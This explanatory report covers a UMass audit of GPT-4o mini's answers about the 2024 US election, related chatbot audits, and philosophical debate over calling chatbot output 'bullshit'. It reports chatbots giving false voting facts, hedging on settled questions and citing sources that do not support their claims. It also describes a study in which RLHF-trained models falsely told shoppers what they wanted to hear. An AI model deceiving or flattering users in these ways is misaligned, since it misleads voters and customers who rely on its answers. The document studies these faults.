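# The UMass study of ChatGPT's answers about the 2024 US elections

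## What is the UMass study, and why was it in the news before the 2026 midterms?

*Inaccuracies, omissions, and bullshit* (Jang, McGregor and Neill, 2026) found that ChatGPT largely failed to give its users accurate, reliable and trustworthy information about politics and voting in the last two weeks before the US elections of November 5, 2024. The study was an audit, a test in which researchers put chosen questions to a system from outside and grade the answers. ChatGPT is OpenAI's chatbot. It lets people converse with a large language model, which is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. The answers in the study came from GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's small models. Some contained inaccuracies, and some omitted things a voter would need. Others hedged, or avoided a definite answer, sometimes on matters where the facts are settled. The researchers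 also found what they call "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to whether it is true.

The paper appeared in 2026 in the academic journal *Information, Communication & Society*. Its connection to UMass is its first author, Heesoo Jang, an assistant professor of media law and ethics in the journalism department of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, according to UMass Amherst's faculty page *Heesoo Jang*. Jang had only recently started there when the team gathered its material. UMass Amherst (2024) announced in March 2024 that Jang would start in September. The second author, Shannon McGregor, is an associate professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill's journalism school, where Jang earned a doctorate. McGregor is also a principal investigator at the university's Center for Information, Technology, and Public Life (CITAP),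 according to CITAP's *Shannon McGregor*. The third author is Lorcan Neill.

Jang researched journalism before turning to chatbots. Jang worked at a fact-checking platform in Seoul before graduate school, and at the University of North Carolina (UNC) took part in research on how reporters covered candidates in the 2022 midterms who denied the result of the 2020 presidential election. According to UNC's summary, reporters failed to refute such claims clearly. By June 2024 Jang was asking whether language models refuted them clearly. In *How Do AI-Based Chatbots Respond to Questions about Electoral Disinformation?*, Bruns (2024) took notes on a conference talk in which Jang proposed prompting the models systematically on contested election topics and judging whether the replies were clear about democratic practices and adhered to democratic norms. The UMass paper appears to carry out that proposal,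 four months later and during the presidential campaign.

### The dates, and two misreadings

The team collected the answers less than two weeks before election day, which means between October 23 and November 4, 2024. Publication took much longer. The Social Science Research Council, a US research body, had listed the paper in its online index by late August 2026, and the radio coverage came two months later.

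On October 28, 2026, six days before the midterms, the public radio station WAMC in Albany, New York, ran a story about a new study by a UMass Amherst researcher and colleagues on AI-produced misinformation about the 2024 election. The story, *‘Bull$@#%’* (2026), had a headline that opened with a censored swear word, and the station tagged it "ChatGPT" and "2024 elections". The headline does not give the paper's title, but the story is almost certainly about Jang and colleagues' paper, because the university, the co-authors, the chatbot, the election year and the swear word all fit.

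About half an hour after publication, the station changed the headline to *UMass researcher, colleagues tackle AI-produced election misinformation in new study* (WAMC, 2026), which dropped the year. The new web address began with "election 2026", and WAMC also filed the story under its midterm coverage. Every answer in the study dates from 2024, but a reader who saw the story this way could easily conclude that researchers had just caught ChatGPT misinforming people about the midterms. The study doesn't show how the chatbots available to voters in October 2026 performed, and the products had changed since 2024. States United's *AI and Elections*, a test that a US election-protection group ran before the midterms, found that accuracy was improving, though the answers were still incomplete and inconsistent. A reader who wants to know how chatbots handled the 2026 races needs a test like that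 one, or the dashboard that Abazorius (2026) describes in *Q&A*, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used to follow popular chatbots' answers about the midterms in real time.

The word "tackle" in both headlines can also mislead, because it suggests that the researchers tested a way to fight misinformation. They tested a chatbot as a source of misinformation and found its answers inadequate. A different team did test a way to fight election misinformation that autumn, and the two stories are easy to confuse because they came out two weeks apart. *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026) describes work at Washington University in St. Louis and the California Institute of Technology that used AI to counter false claims about elections.

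### Why a two-year-old test made news

The story was timely because early voting was under way. WAMC's summary contrasted attack ads, which people expect to be less than honest, with a technology that many now use for quick fact-checks. Three weeks earlier, Javaid (2026) had reported for National Public Radio (NPR), in *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates*, that some voters were asking AI to help them research their ballots and even decide whom to vote for. The day before the election, McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

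The number of people who use chatbots explains some of the concern. McQue's article cites a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they search for information with them. That is roughly one adult in five. The number who ask about elections must be smaller, since the survey figure covers information of every kind, but even a small share of that group would be millions of people.

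### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in the user's question as a string of tokens and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The software picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the string and runs the computation again on the longer string, and so on until the answer is complete. If c is the question and x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product of these steps:

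P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The product has no term for whether the answer is true. Its probabilities come from training, in which engineers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its billions of numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Much of that text is accurate, so the most likely continuation is often true, which is why chatbots get a great deal right. But training rewards matching the text, so it favors true answers only to the extent that the text states them often and consistently.

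A model can write fluent sentences that are false because its training text contains far more examples of English grammar than of any particular local fact. The opening hours of one county's election office may appear only twice, once with last year's hours, but the model will produce a well-formed sentence about the office whether or not the hours are right. Such errors are usually called "hallucinations", which Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, a study of the 2024 UK general election, defines as responses containing false, misleading or made-up information presented as fact. Fortune (2024) carried an Associated Press report on tests in which chatbots sent voters to polling places that do not exist. A model can easily invent a polling place because addresses follow a predictable form, such as a number, a street, and a school or church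 hall.

After this first training, developers put the model through a second round that favours answers which human raters, or other models, prefer. This teaches a model that continues text to reply to questions, and gives the company some influence over how it replies. By Bruns's account, Jang argued in the June 2024 talk that companies design their chatbots to avoid committing themselves on divisive questions, because a definite answer could cause trouble for the company. If so, hedging is at least partly the developer's choice, whereas hallucination results from the way the model generates text.

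Election rules are an especially difficult subject for a chatbot, partly because they differ by state. Pennsylvania requires people to register before they vote and North Dakota has no voter registration, so "How do I register?" has no single right answer, and the person asking may not think to mention where they live. Rules about clothing also vary. In a report on chatbots and elections, AI Democracy Projects (2024) noted that 21 states, including Texas, forbid voters to wear campaign apparel at the polls. When its testers asked OpenAI's GPT-4 in January 2024 about wearing a MAGA hat to vote in Texas, the model answered that Texas law allowed it. By the report's count, that answer would have been right in most states. The answer doesn't show why the model got Texas wrong, but it may have applied the more common rule.

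The rules also change between elections, but text about the old rules remains. Until 2019, Pennsylvania closed voter registration 30 days before an election. A law passed that year moved the deadline to 15 days before, which made it October 19 in 2020, October 24 in 2022 and October 21 in 2024. A model trained on pages from all those years has seen several well-attested deadlines, only one of which is correct for a given election. Models also learn nothing from text written after their training data ends. OpenAI's training data for GPT-4o mini ran to October 2023, nine months before Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race. A chatbot can get newer information by searching the web and adding the pages it finds to the prompt, but the model still composes its answer token by token from whatever the search found.

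### Chatbot errors and deliberate deception

Misinformation usually means false or misleading information, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. "AI-produced election misinformation" therefore covers two quite different things, and the UMass study is about only one of them.

The more familiar one is people using AI to deceive. They make deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, recordings or videos of real people, and they write propaganda in bulk. In August 2024 Donald Trump posted AI-made images that falsely suggested that Taylor Swift had endorsed him, and Swift cited the episode when she endorsed Kamala Harris. In *Voter vigilance key as AI election misinformation gets more realistic*, a WAMC report from twelve days before the station covered the UMass study, Ashley (2026) found that such material was becoming more realistic and more common ahead of the midterms.

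A chatbot can mislead a voter without anyone intending it, for example by giving the wrong date when the voter asks about a deadline. Because the voter sought out the answer, they may have less reason to be on guard than someone scrolling past a stranger's political post.

Safeguards against deception do little about errors like these. According to PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, in 2024 Meta required advertisers to disclose AI in political ads, TikTok automatically labelled some AI-generated content, and OpenAI banned the use of its services for political campaigns and blocked the generation of images of real people. Experts told PolitiFact that safeguards and legislation had limited AI's potential for harmful political speech. Jang and colleagues conclude that voluntary industry safeguards fail to protect democratic information environments. Both conclusions can be right, because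 a rule against fake photographs of a candidate doesn't affect whether ChatGPT gives the correct registration deadline.

In practice the two problems overlap. Introducing an interview with Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Hendrix (2026) pointed out in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that people use chatbots both to find election information and to create it. Norden said that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation, and that some of that misinformation involves conspiracy theories that AI helps to support. A propagandist's false claim can also end up in a model's training text or search results, and the model can then repeat it in an honest-looking answer to someone who never saw the original.

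Deepfakes are easier for outsiders to find than wrong answers from a chatbot. A deepfake has to circulate to work, so reporters and researchers can collect examples. *The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026) did this for elections around the world in 2024, using two tracking projects that had logged publicly known uses of generative AI. A wrong answer in a private chat rarely becomes public. The only person who sees it usually asked because they did not know the answer, so they are unlikely to notice the mistake. To find many such errors, researchers have to ask the questions themselves and check the replies against the actual rules.

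## How did the researchers test ChatGPT, and what did they find?

Jang and colleagues say in their paper's abstract that ChatGPT largely failed its users, but they give no percentage for this main finding. In the abstract, they name the model, the collection period, the general type of method and four kinds of fault. They don't give the number of questions or answers, the wording of any question, the share of answers with each fault, or how often the graders agreed with one another, and they quote none of ChatGPT's replies. The abstract therefore supports the claim that the answers were poor overall, but not that, for example, half of them were wrong.

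The researchers set out to judge the quality and implications of ChatGPT's answers as well as their accuracy, so "largely failed" doesn't necessarily mean that most answers were false. Of the four faults they list, only inaccuracy requires a false statement. A chatbot could get most facts right and still omit so much, or be so vague, that voters couldn't rely on it.

### How the audit worked

The team describes its audit as "mixed-methods", meaning it combined quantitative and qualitative work. In the quantitative part of such studies, graders usually label the answers separately, using a codebook that defines when each label applies, and the team counts the labels. The qualitative part is close reading, which can reveal problems that a count misses, such as an answer that presents a false claim as one of two reasonable opinions. Some teams read the answers first to find out which labels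 they need. In the abstract, this team doesn't explain how it fitted the two parts together.

The questions covered both politics and how to vote, and the two kinds call for different standards. A coder can check an answer about a registration deadline against the state's published rule. A coder also has to check the facts in an answer about whether the 2020 election was fair, but the wording matters more there, because a reply with no false statements can still leave the reader thinking that the result is in doubt.

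The researchers tested GPT-4o mini, a reasonable choice if they wanted to see what ordinary users saw. OpenAI had added the model to ChatGPT in July 2024 and switched free users to it once they had used up their allowance of the larger GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini was weaker than GPT-4o, so its mistakes don't show how well OpenAI's best product would have done. It is unclear from the abstract whether the team typed its questions into the ChatGPT app or sent them through OpenAI's interface for programmers. The two can give different answers because OpenAI adds its own instructions and features to the app.

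The grading is where the missing figures matter most. Two people will nearly always agree on whether a date is right, but they may well disagree on whether a cautious answer is hedging. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the coders' raw agreement for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but at the same rates. Suppose two coders read 100 answers, each finds hedging in 20, and they agree on 86. Coders labeling at random at those rates would agree on 68 answers (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68), so kappa is only (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.56. Researchers often want a kappa closer to 0.8. Without a reported kappa, it is safer to treat the four labels as descriptions of faults the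 team saw than as measurements.

Other teams have graded chatbots differently. Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* describes the AI Democracy Projects test of January 2024, in which election officials and AI researchers rated the replies together. Officials know the local rules, which helps them spot wrong or incomplete answers. In 2026 a Princeton team used two AI models from different companies as judges. This makes it cheap to grade a very large number of answers, but the judges may share some of the weaknesses of the system they are grading.

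### Four faults, one question

The abstract names the four faults but doesn't define them, so this example uses their usual meanings to show how they differ. Suppose a voter had asked before the 2024 election, "Can I register to vote on election day in Pennsylvania?" The answer was no, because the state's deadline was October 21. The four replies below were invented for this report.

| Fault | Invented answer |
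|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | "Yes. Take proof of your address to your polling place on November 5 and you can register and vote there." |
| Omission | "No, Pennsylvania does not offer registration on election day." |
| Hedging | "Some states allow registration on election day and others do not. Rules can change, so ask your local election office." |
| Bullshit | "No. Pennsylvania ended election day registration in 2012, after a review found that it caused long lines." |

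The inaccurate answer is the most harmful of the four, since a voter who trusted it would turn up on November 5 unable to vote. An answer can also be inaccurate because it is out of date. If the chatbot had replied, "No, registration closes 30 days before the election," the "no" would have been correct, but the deadline would have been the one Pennsylvania dropped in 2019. Someone who read that on October 15 might have given up with six days left to register.

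Nevada, unlike Pennsylvania, allows voters to register on election day, but in the January 2024 test that Fortune covered, four of the five models wrongly answered that voters had to register weeks earlier. A model that always answered "no" when asked whether voters can register on election day would be right about Pennsylvania and wrong about Nevada, so a test that covered only one of those states could make it look much better or worse than it was.

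Everything in the second answer is true, but it leaves out the registration deadline and how to apply, which a voter asking in early October also needed to know. By the time the UMass team began collecting answers, Pennsylvania's deadline had passed, and it would have been more useful to tell people how to check whether they were already registered. A voter whose name is missing from the rolls at the polling place can ask for a provisional ballot, which officials count if they later confirm that the person was eligible and had registered in time.

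Omission is hard to grade because a strict coder could find something missing from almost any short answer. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), an audit of six models by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation and extremism, offers a workable test. It counts an answer as incomplete if it lacks qualifications, exceptions or details "necessary to act on it". By that test, the Pennsylvania answer should include the deadline but can leave out the history of the law.

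The hedging answer is also true, and its advice to ask the election office is good. But it leaves out the definite answer to the voter's question, whereas the answer with the omission at least includes the "no". The hedging answer would be a sensible reply to someone who hadn't named a state, so a coder can't recognize hedging from the answer alone and has to check whether the question had a settled answer.

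A test that looked only for false statements would miss this fault, which can be common. When ISD gave six models false or misleading claims in English, all of them refuted the claims at high rates, and none affirmed them more than 4% of the time. But Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedging replies 22% of the time, and Google's Gemini did so 18% of the time.

The last answer in the table gives the correct rule but a made-up reason for it. Pennsylvania couldn't have ended election day registration in 2012 because it didn't have it. The false explanation is also an inaccuracy, but the word "bullshit" means that the sentence is there because it sounds like an explanation, whether or not it is true. A coder can't observe that directly and can only look for signs of it, such as confident detail that no source supports.

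Because the faults overlap, the labelling rules can change the results. If coders may give an answer two labels, the shares of the four faults can add up to more than 100%. If they have to choose one, calling the invented history "bullshit" lowers the count of inaccuracies. Anyone comparing the study's categories with another audit's would need to know which rule each team used.

### Where the interest in hedging came from

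A cautious answer can be a fault, though less obviously than a wrong deadline, and Jang had argued for this view before the team collected any answers. According to Bruns's account of the June 2024 conference talk, Jang started with election denial rather than chatbots. A majority of Republican nominees in the previous US midterms had denied or questioned the 2020 result, and similar groups had appeared in Brazil. Jang argued that most existing theories assume a stable democracy, and that researchers should instead begin with an explicit commitment to democratic norms. Under this approach, fairly contested elections are both a norm and an ideal, and denying their results is an especially serious violation.

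By that standard, a chatbot is at fault when it avoids committing itself by presenting both sides of a settled question. Jang said that AI tools are explicitly instructed not to judge either side of major "culture war" debates as good or bad, and worried that this could damage public trust in democratic processes.

There is a good case for some of this caution. People disagree about abortion or immigration partly because they have different values, and many of them wouldn't want a company's chatbot to tell millions of users which side is right. The case for caution is much weaker on questions of fact. Officials certified the 2020 result and courts rejected the challenges to it, so a reply that gives both sides equal weight leaves the user less well informed than a plain answer would. Questions that mix facts and values are harder, such as whether a state's voting law is fair. A good reply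 could state clearly what the law requires and let the user judge its fairness.

Of the standards Jang proposed for judging replies, clarity about democratic practices is the easiest to apply mechanically. Judging whether a reply adheres to democratic norms, or what it implies for democracy, depends on what the grader thinks a chatbot should do for democracy. A grader who thought a chatbot should stay neutral wherever the public is divided would mark some of the same answers differently. That doesn't make the standard wrong, but a finding of "hedging" partly reflects the standard. The later paper similarly covers accuracy, quality and implications. The talk only described a plan, so it isn't evidence of which questions the team asked that October.

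### What the design cannot show

The team tested only GPT-4o mini, so its results can't show whether chatbots in general share the faults. Finding out requires asking several systems the same questions. In another mixed-methods audit, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) examined Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini in ten languages during the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. All six models in ISD's audit did worse in Spanish than in English, so results in one language may not hold for voters who use another.

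The short collection period was useful because it captured ChatGPT's answers when many voters were making up their minds. But it gives a single snapshot of a product that OpenAI kept changing. The company launched ChatGPT's web search on October 31, 2024, in the middle of the period. Tracking such changes requires repeated surveys. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025) describes a survey of more than 12,000 questions, run on 12 models almost daily from July through November. The survey also varied the content and format of its questions systematically, which makes it possible to distinguish changes in a model from the effects of wording.

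Chance also affects what an audit finds, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If a model gets a certain deadline wrong in one reply out of five, a researcher who asks once has an 80% chance of missing the error. Asking five separate times lowers that chance to 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The abstract doesn't mention whether the team repeated its questions.

Any overall error rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of easy questions wrong and 40% of hard ones. It would get 22.5% of a list wrong if half the questions were hard, but 8.5% if only one in ten were. Researchers have good reasons to choose hard and contested questions, since that is where they expect harm. But the error rate on such a list matches the rate voters encounter only if the list resembles what voters ask.

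ChatGPT can also remember a user's earlier conversations and adapt its answers to them, which most audits ignore. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes a way to account for this. In the last days before the 2026 midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine asked the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Asking twice in each setting let the researchers see how much the answers varied by chance before attributing any difference to memory. The Princeton study looked mainly for partisan slant, which its AI judges scored from −3 to +3, so it complements a test of accuracy but can't replace one.

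The UMass team studied ChatGPT's answers, not the people who received them, so the abstract refers to "potential" democratic harms. It would take a study of voters to find out whether someone given the wrong deadline believed it and stayed home, or checked with the county and voted as planned.

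## What do the authors mean by "bullshit" and "generative governance"?

Jang and colleagues use "bullshit" for a fault in ChatGPT's answers and "generative governance" for the power of the company that supplies those answers. They briefly define "generative governance" in the abstract but don't define "bullshit". This matters because philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot can bullshit at all, and some who think it can would apply the word to every answer it gives.

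### The liar and the bullshitter

Frankfurt set out the idea in "On Bullshit", a 1986 essay that became a short book in 2005. He argues that a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Suppose a campaign worker knows that the polls close at 8 p.m. and tells the other party's voters that they close at 9. The worker is lying. A colleague who doesn't know when the polls close, but wants to look well informed, might also confidently say "9 p.m." The colleague would be bullshitting even if the polls did close at 9. University of Kent's *Learning from AI’s Bullshit* draws the same contrast between politicians who want people to believe something they know is false and politicians who only want to seem competent.

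In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt wrote that bullshitters always misrepresent their "enterprise", meaning what they are up to, even if they don't mislead anyone about the facts or their own beliefs. The colleague appears to be passing on information but is really trying to impress. Frankfurt thought bullshit more corrosive than lying, because a liar at least recognizes that the truth matters.

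Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff University, lists four conditions in Frankfurt's account. On this account, bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true, don't care what their audience ends up believing, and intend to hide that they are bullshitting. The fourth condition is that nobody can lie and bullshit at once. Fisher's example is a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do. Other philosophers have offered counterexamples to all four conditions, and some prefer a different definition, such as speaking without adequate evidence. That definition would suit an audit better, since a coder can look for evidence.

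### Does ChatGPT bullshit?

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that it does in a 2024 paper with the same title as the Language Log post. They were partly objecting to the word "hallucination". Hallucinating means perceiving something that isn't there, but a language model doesn't perceive anything. The word also suggests a malfunction, even though a model produces false sentences by the same process as true ones. Hicks and colleagues therefore applied the word "bullshit" to ChatGPT's output in general, including its true statements.

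They distinguished hard bullshit from soft bullshit, which is speech produced without concern for truth and without any intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. They argued that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it can't intend to convey the truth, and if it has some, they presumably match what its makers designed it to do, which is to produce text that reads as though a person wrote it. They argued that being right more often than chance doesn't change this, because good human bullshit usually contains some truth too.

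Hard bullshit adds the intention to mislead people about the speaker's purpose, as in Frankfurt's original account. Hicks and colleagues suggested more tentatively that ChatGPT has the function of imitating a human speaker, that a function can stand in for an intention, and that the imitation misleads people about what they are dealing with. They accepted that this argument depends on controversial views about minds. It also seems weaker when people know they are using a chatbot, since most of them aren't deceived about whether a person is writing to them.

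The UMass team must be using "bullshit" more narrowly than Hicks and colleagues, who apply it to all of ChatGPT's output. If every answer from GPT-4o mini were bullshit, including correct registration deadlines, the team couldn't list it as one of four separate faults. They probably mean answers that show signs of indifference to the truth, such as invented detail. A reader can accept that some of ChatGPT's election answers were bullshit in this sense and still reject the claim that all of its output is.

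Some critics reject the word altogether because they think only a speaker with a mind can be indifferent to the truth. Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* makes this objection briefly, and Fisher develops it. Hicks and colleagues can answer that indifference is just the absence of concern, so a mindless system is trivially indifferent. But Fisher points out that bullshitters also have to say something, and saying something normally requires intentions. Wind in the trees, for example, can make a "shhh" sound without telling anyone to be quiet.

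Fisher keeps the word because chatbots, unlike the wind, are designed to answer questions, and users take the answers as information. Fisher proposes the term "mindless bullshitting" for cases where a system answers a factual question with content it hasn't assessed for truth or falsity. Whether the term applies is a question about engineering rather than minds, because it depends on whether the system includes any step that checks the answer.

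In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. Fisher knew of no such incident, but ChatGPT described one at a garden party or similar event in the summer of 1992, with photographers present. Given the same prompt in November, ChatGPT replied that there was no record of it. The difference may have been chance rather than a sign that ChatGPT had begun checking its answers, since other users still got false stories from similar prompts.

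By Fisher's definition, a system that looks up an answer before giving it isn't bullshitting, even if the source is poor and the answer is wrong. A correct answer still counts as bullshit if nothing has checked it. This definition is a sensible way to assess how a product works, but it is awkward to use in an audit because a coder who sees only the text can't always tell where an answer came from. Two identical sentences about a registration deadline could be classified differently if one came from a web search and the other from the model alone.

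One can also argue that chatbots aren't indifferent to truth, because their training may reward accuracy. In a model's second round of training, people rate its answers. If they check facts and mark down false answers, the model becomes less likely to give them. The truth then influences what the model produces, whether or not it has a mind.

The strength of this defense depends on what the raters can check. Most raters know the capital of France, so they will mark down a wrong answer. Few know when Pennsylvania closes voter registration, and a rater who doesn't look it up may prefer a confident wrong date to an admission of uncertainty. In that case the training rewards answers that seem true, which is close to what Hicks and colleagues say chatbots are built to produce. Researchers can test this by comparing a model before and after such training.

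### An attempt to measure indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, made that comparison. They devised a "Bullshit Index" that measures how closely a model's claims follow its own estimates of what is true. For each statement, the researchers first ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the probability p that it assigns to the statement being true. They call this the model's "internal belief". They then record its explicit claim y, which is 1 if the model presents the statement as true and 0 if it presents it as false. The index is

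BI = 1 − |r|, where r = [(μ₁ − μ₀) / σ] × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average p for the statements the model labels true, μ₀ is the average for those it labels false, σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements it labels true. Because r is a correlation, it ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 to four statements. If it calls the first two true and the others false, r is about 0.99 and the index is about 0.01. If it calls only the first and third true, its claims are weakly related to its estimates, so r falls to about 0.14 and the index rises to about 0.86. If it reversed every answer from the first case, r would be about −0.99 and the index would again be about 0.01. This fits Frankfurt's account, because a consistent liar's claims depend on the truth as much as an honest speaker's do, and only the sign of r distinguishes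 them.

The index deliberately leaves out accuracy. A model gets a low bullshit score if it assigns a high probability to an outdated deadline and then gives that deadline to the user, because its claim matches its estimate. Liang and colleagues treat that as an honest mistake. An auditor would still mark the answer wrong, and a voter who relied on it could miss the deadline.

In the main experiment, an AI assistant in a simulated shop helped shoppers choose products and could see product details that they couldn't. The researchers varied whether the cheapest item had the feature the shopper wanted, lacked it, or had no information listed for it. They tested small open models from Meta before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings. Here the ratings reflected the shopper's immediate satisfaction.

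| What the assistant could see about the feature | Claimed the item had it, before RLHF | Claimed the item had it, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The item had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The item lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures are for Llama-3-8b. The index also rose by about 0.29 on its scale of 0 to 1. The training seems to have weakened the link between the model's estimates and its claims more than it harmed the estimates themselves. Meanwhile, evaluators liked the answers more and gave over 80% of them the top rating.

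The result weakens the defense that training rewards accuracy, since here it rewarded telling shoppers what they wanted to hear. But the researchers chose a reward that made this likely, and they tested it on small models in a shopping setting. OpenAI doesn't have to reward satisfaction alone, and the experiment can't show how OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini. The result is also awkward for Hicks and colleagues because, if the index measures indifference, then indifference comes in degrees and depends on training, so language models don't all share it equally.

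The index may not measure indifference. The "belief" is the probability that the model gives to the first token of a multiple-choice answer, and rewording the question might change it. The claim can take only two values, so a reply that avoids answering doesn't fit naturally into either. The index would also be undefined for a model that called every statement true, because there would be no μ₀ to calculate, even though answering this way would suggest strong indifference.

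Liang and colleagues also looked for four kinds of wording: empty rhetoric, unverified claims, "weasel words" such as "many experts say", and paltering (using true statements to mislead). In the shopping test, paltering became the most harmful of the four after RLHF, and its estimated effect on how well people's choices served them nearly doubled. An election answer can do similar harm if it correctly describes how to register online but leaves out that the deadline has passed.

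Liang and colleagues tested several models on political prompts, including GPT-4o mini, the model in the UMass study. They found weasel words in 83% of its replies to prompts about political opinions, compared with 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the prompts raised conspiracy theories in bad faith, the figure for GPT-4o mini was 91%. This fits the UMass team's finding that ChatGPT hedged. It doesn't confirm the team's finding of bullshit, because Liang and colleagues count as bullshit much of what the UMass team lists separately as hedging.

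Another AI model, OpenAI's o3-mini, did the labeling. The researchers also asked people to label answers, but they hardly agreed with one another. They scored between 0.03 and 0.18 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The AI judge matched the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time, and always matched it when at least 80% of them agreed. People can evidently recognize blatant cases, but a count that includes borderline ones depends heavily on the coder's instructions. The same is probably true of the UMass team's "bullshit" category.

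### From sorting speech to producing it

Hicks and colleagues also disliked "hallucination" because the word makes it easier for developers to blame the model for false answers instead of taking responsibility. Jang and colleagues address that responsibility with their second idea, generative governance. They use "governance" to mean a company's power to shape the information people get, not the work of governments. A social media company exercises curative governance when it sorts, or curates, what people have said. A company like OpenAI exercises generative governance because it produces the speech itself. Jang and colleagues call the move from curative to generative governance a fundamental evolution in platform power.

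Democracy Reporting International, an organization that promotes democracy, had noticed the change before the US election. In April 2024, its *Are Chatbots misinforming us about the European Elections?* pointed out that technology companies had until then been able to claim that they only classified and ranked content created by others. The organization argued that they were now responsible for what their chatbots produced. One of its test questions, about voting by mail, illustrates the change.

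Suppose a voter in Portugal expects to be away for the 2024 European Parliament election and wonders how to vote by mail, which Portugal did not allow. On social media, the voter sees a post with false instructions for requesting a postal ballot. A person wrote the post, and the company's software ranked it highly because it predicted the voter would be interested. The voter can see which account posted it and when, and perhaps a reply from someone who knows the rules. The writer is responsible for the false instructions, while the company is responsible for how widely it spread the post and whether it added a warning or took the post down.

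If the voter asks a chatbot instead, the company's own software writes the instructions. Democracy Reporting International asked four chatbots how to vote by mail in Portugal. Three gave false instructions, and the fourth, ChatGPT 3.5, gave no answer. The models may have applied what they had learned about postal voting elsewhere to produce instructions that nobody had written before. In that case the company can't attribute them to another author. It trained the model, wrote its standing instructions and let it answer questions about elections.

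The error is also harder to correct. A social media company can delete a false post, but a chatbot composes each answer afresh. Its maker has to change the model, give it better information or stop it from answering, and then ask the question many times to see whether the error has gone. Past users may not hear about the correction, although a company that keeps their conversations could contact them.

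A chatbot's maker also has more ways to serve its own interests than a company that only ranks posts, because it can influence the wording of every answer with one hidden instruction. When Liang and colleagues told AI assistants to serve both the user and an institution whose interests conflicted with the user's, unverified claims from GPT-4o mini became about 26 percentage points more common. The setup was artificial, and the result doesn't show that OpenAI gave ChatGPT any such instruction.

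How fundamental the change is remains debatable. In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri (2024) groups generative AI with social media and search because all of them centralize control over information and use complex algorithms to shape what people see. They also share problems, including unchecked power and the weakening of traditional gatekeepers such as newspapers. In *On moving fast and breaking things . . . again*, Napoli and Adi draw lessons for governing generative AI from mistakes in governing social media. Sorting content can also do as much damage as writing it. A feed that shows one false post to a million voters may mislead more of them than a chatbot that gives the same wrong answer to a thousand. Jang and colleagues' contrast is most convincing about who wrote the false statement, and less useful for judging which kind of company has more influence.

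### Products that do both

Many products now combine curative and generative power. When someone asks a search engine with AI summaries, or a chatbot that can search the web, how to vote by mail, the software first finds and ranks pages that other people wrote, which is the curative step. In the generative step, a language model writes an answer from some of those pages, usually with links.

Such a product could give the Portuguese voter the same bad advice for several reasons. The search might return a page about Spain, which would be a failure of sorting. It might return a page about Portugal whose author got the rules wrong, in which case the author shares the blame. Or it might return the correct page and the model might still write that postal voting is available, which would be a failure of generation. Anyone who opens the link and compares it with the answer can often work out what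 happened.

That only works if the links are good. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, studied Microsoft's Copilot around the German state elections of 2024. Copilot supplied links in 93% of its answers, mostly to reliable sources, and only about 5% to 10% of the answers contained clear factual errors. But in the UK election study, the Reuters Institute found that ChatGPT-4o sometimes linked to websites not directly related to the claim. Democracy Reporting International found broken links, Wikipedia entries that chatbots presented as government information, and links to dictionary entries for Japanese words.

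A link can also make a false answer more convincing. Virginia Commonwealth University's VCU News describes "misgrounding", in which a chatbot cites a real source for a claim that the source doesn't support. A voter who sees the election authority's name under such an answer may reasonably assume that the authority said it. The company has then produced a false statement and made it look as if it came from the authority, which a feed that displays the authority's own page doesn't do.

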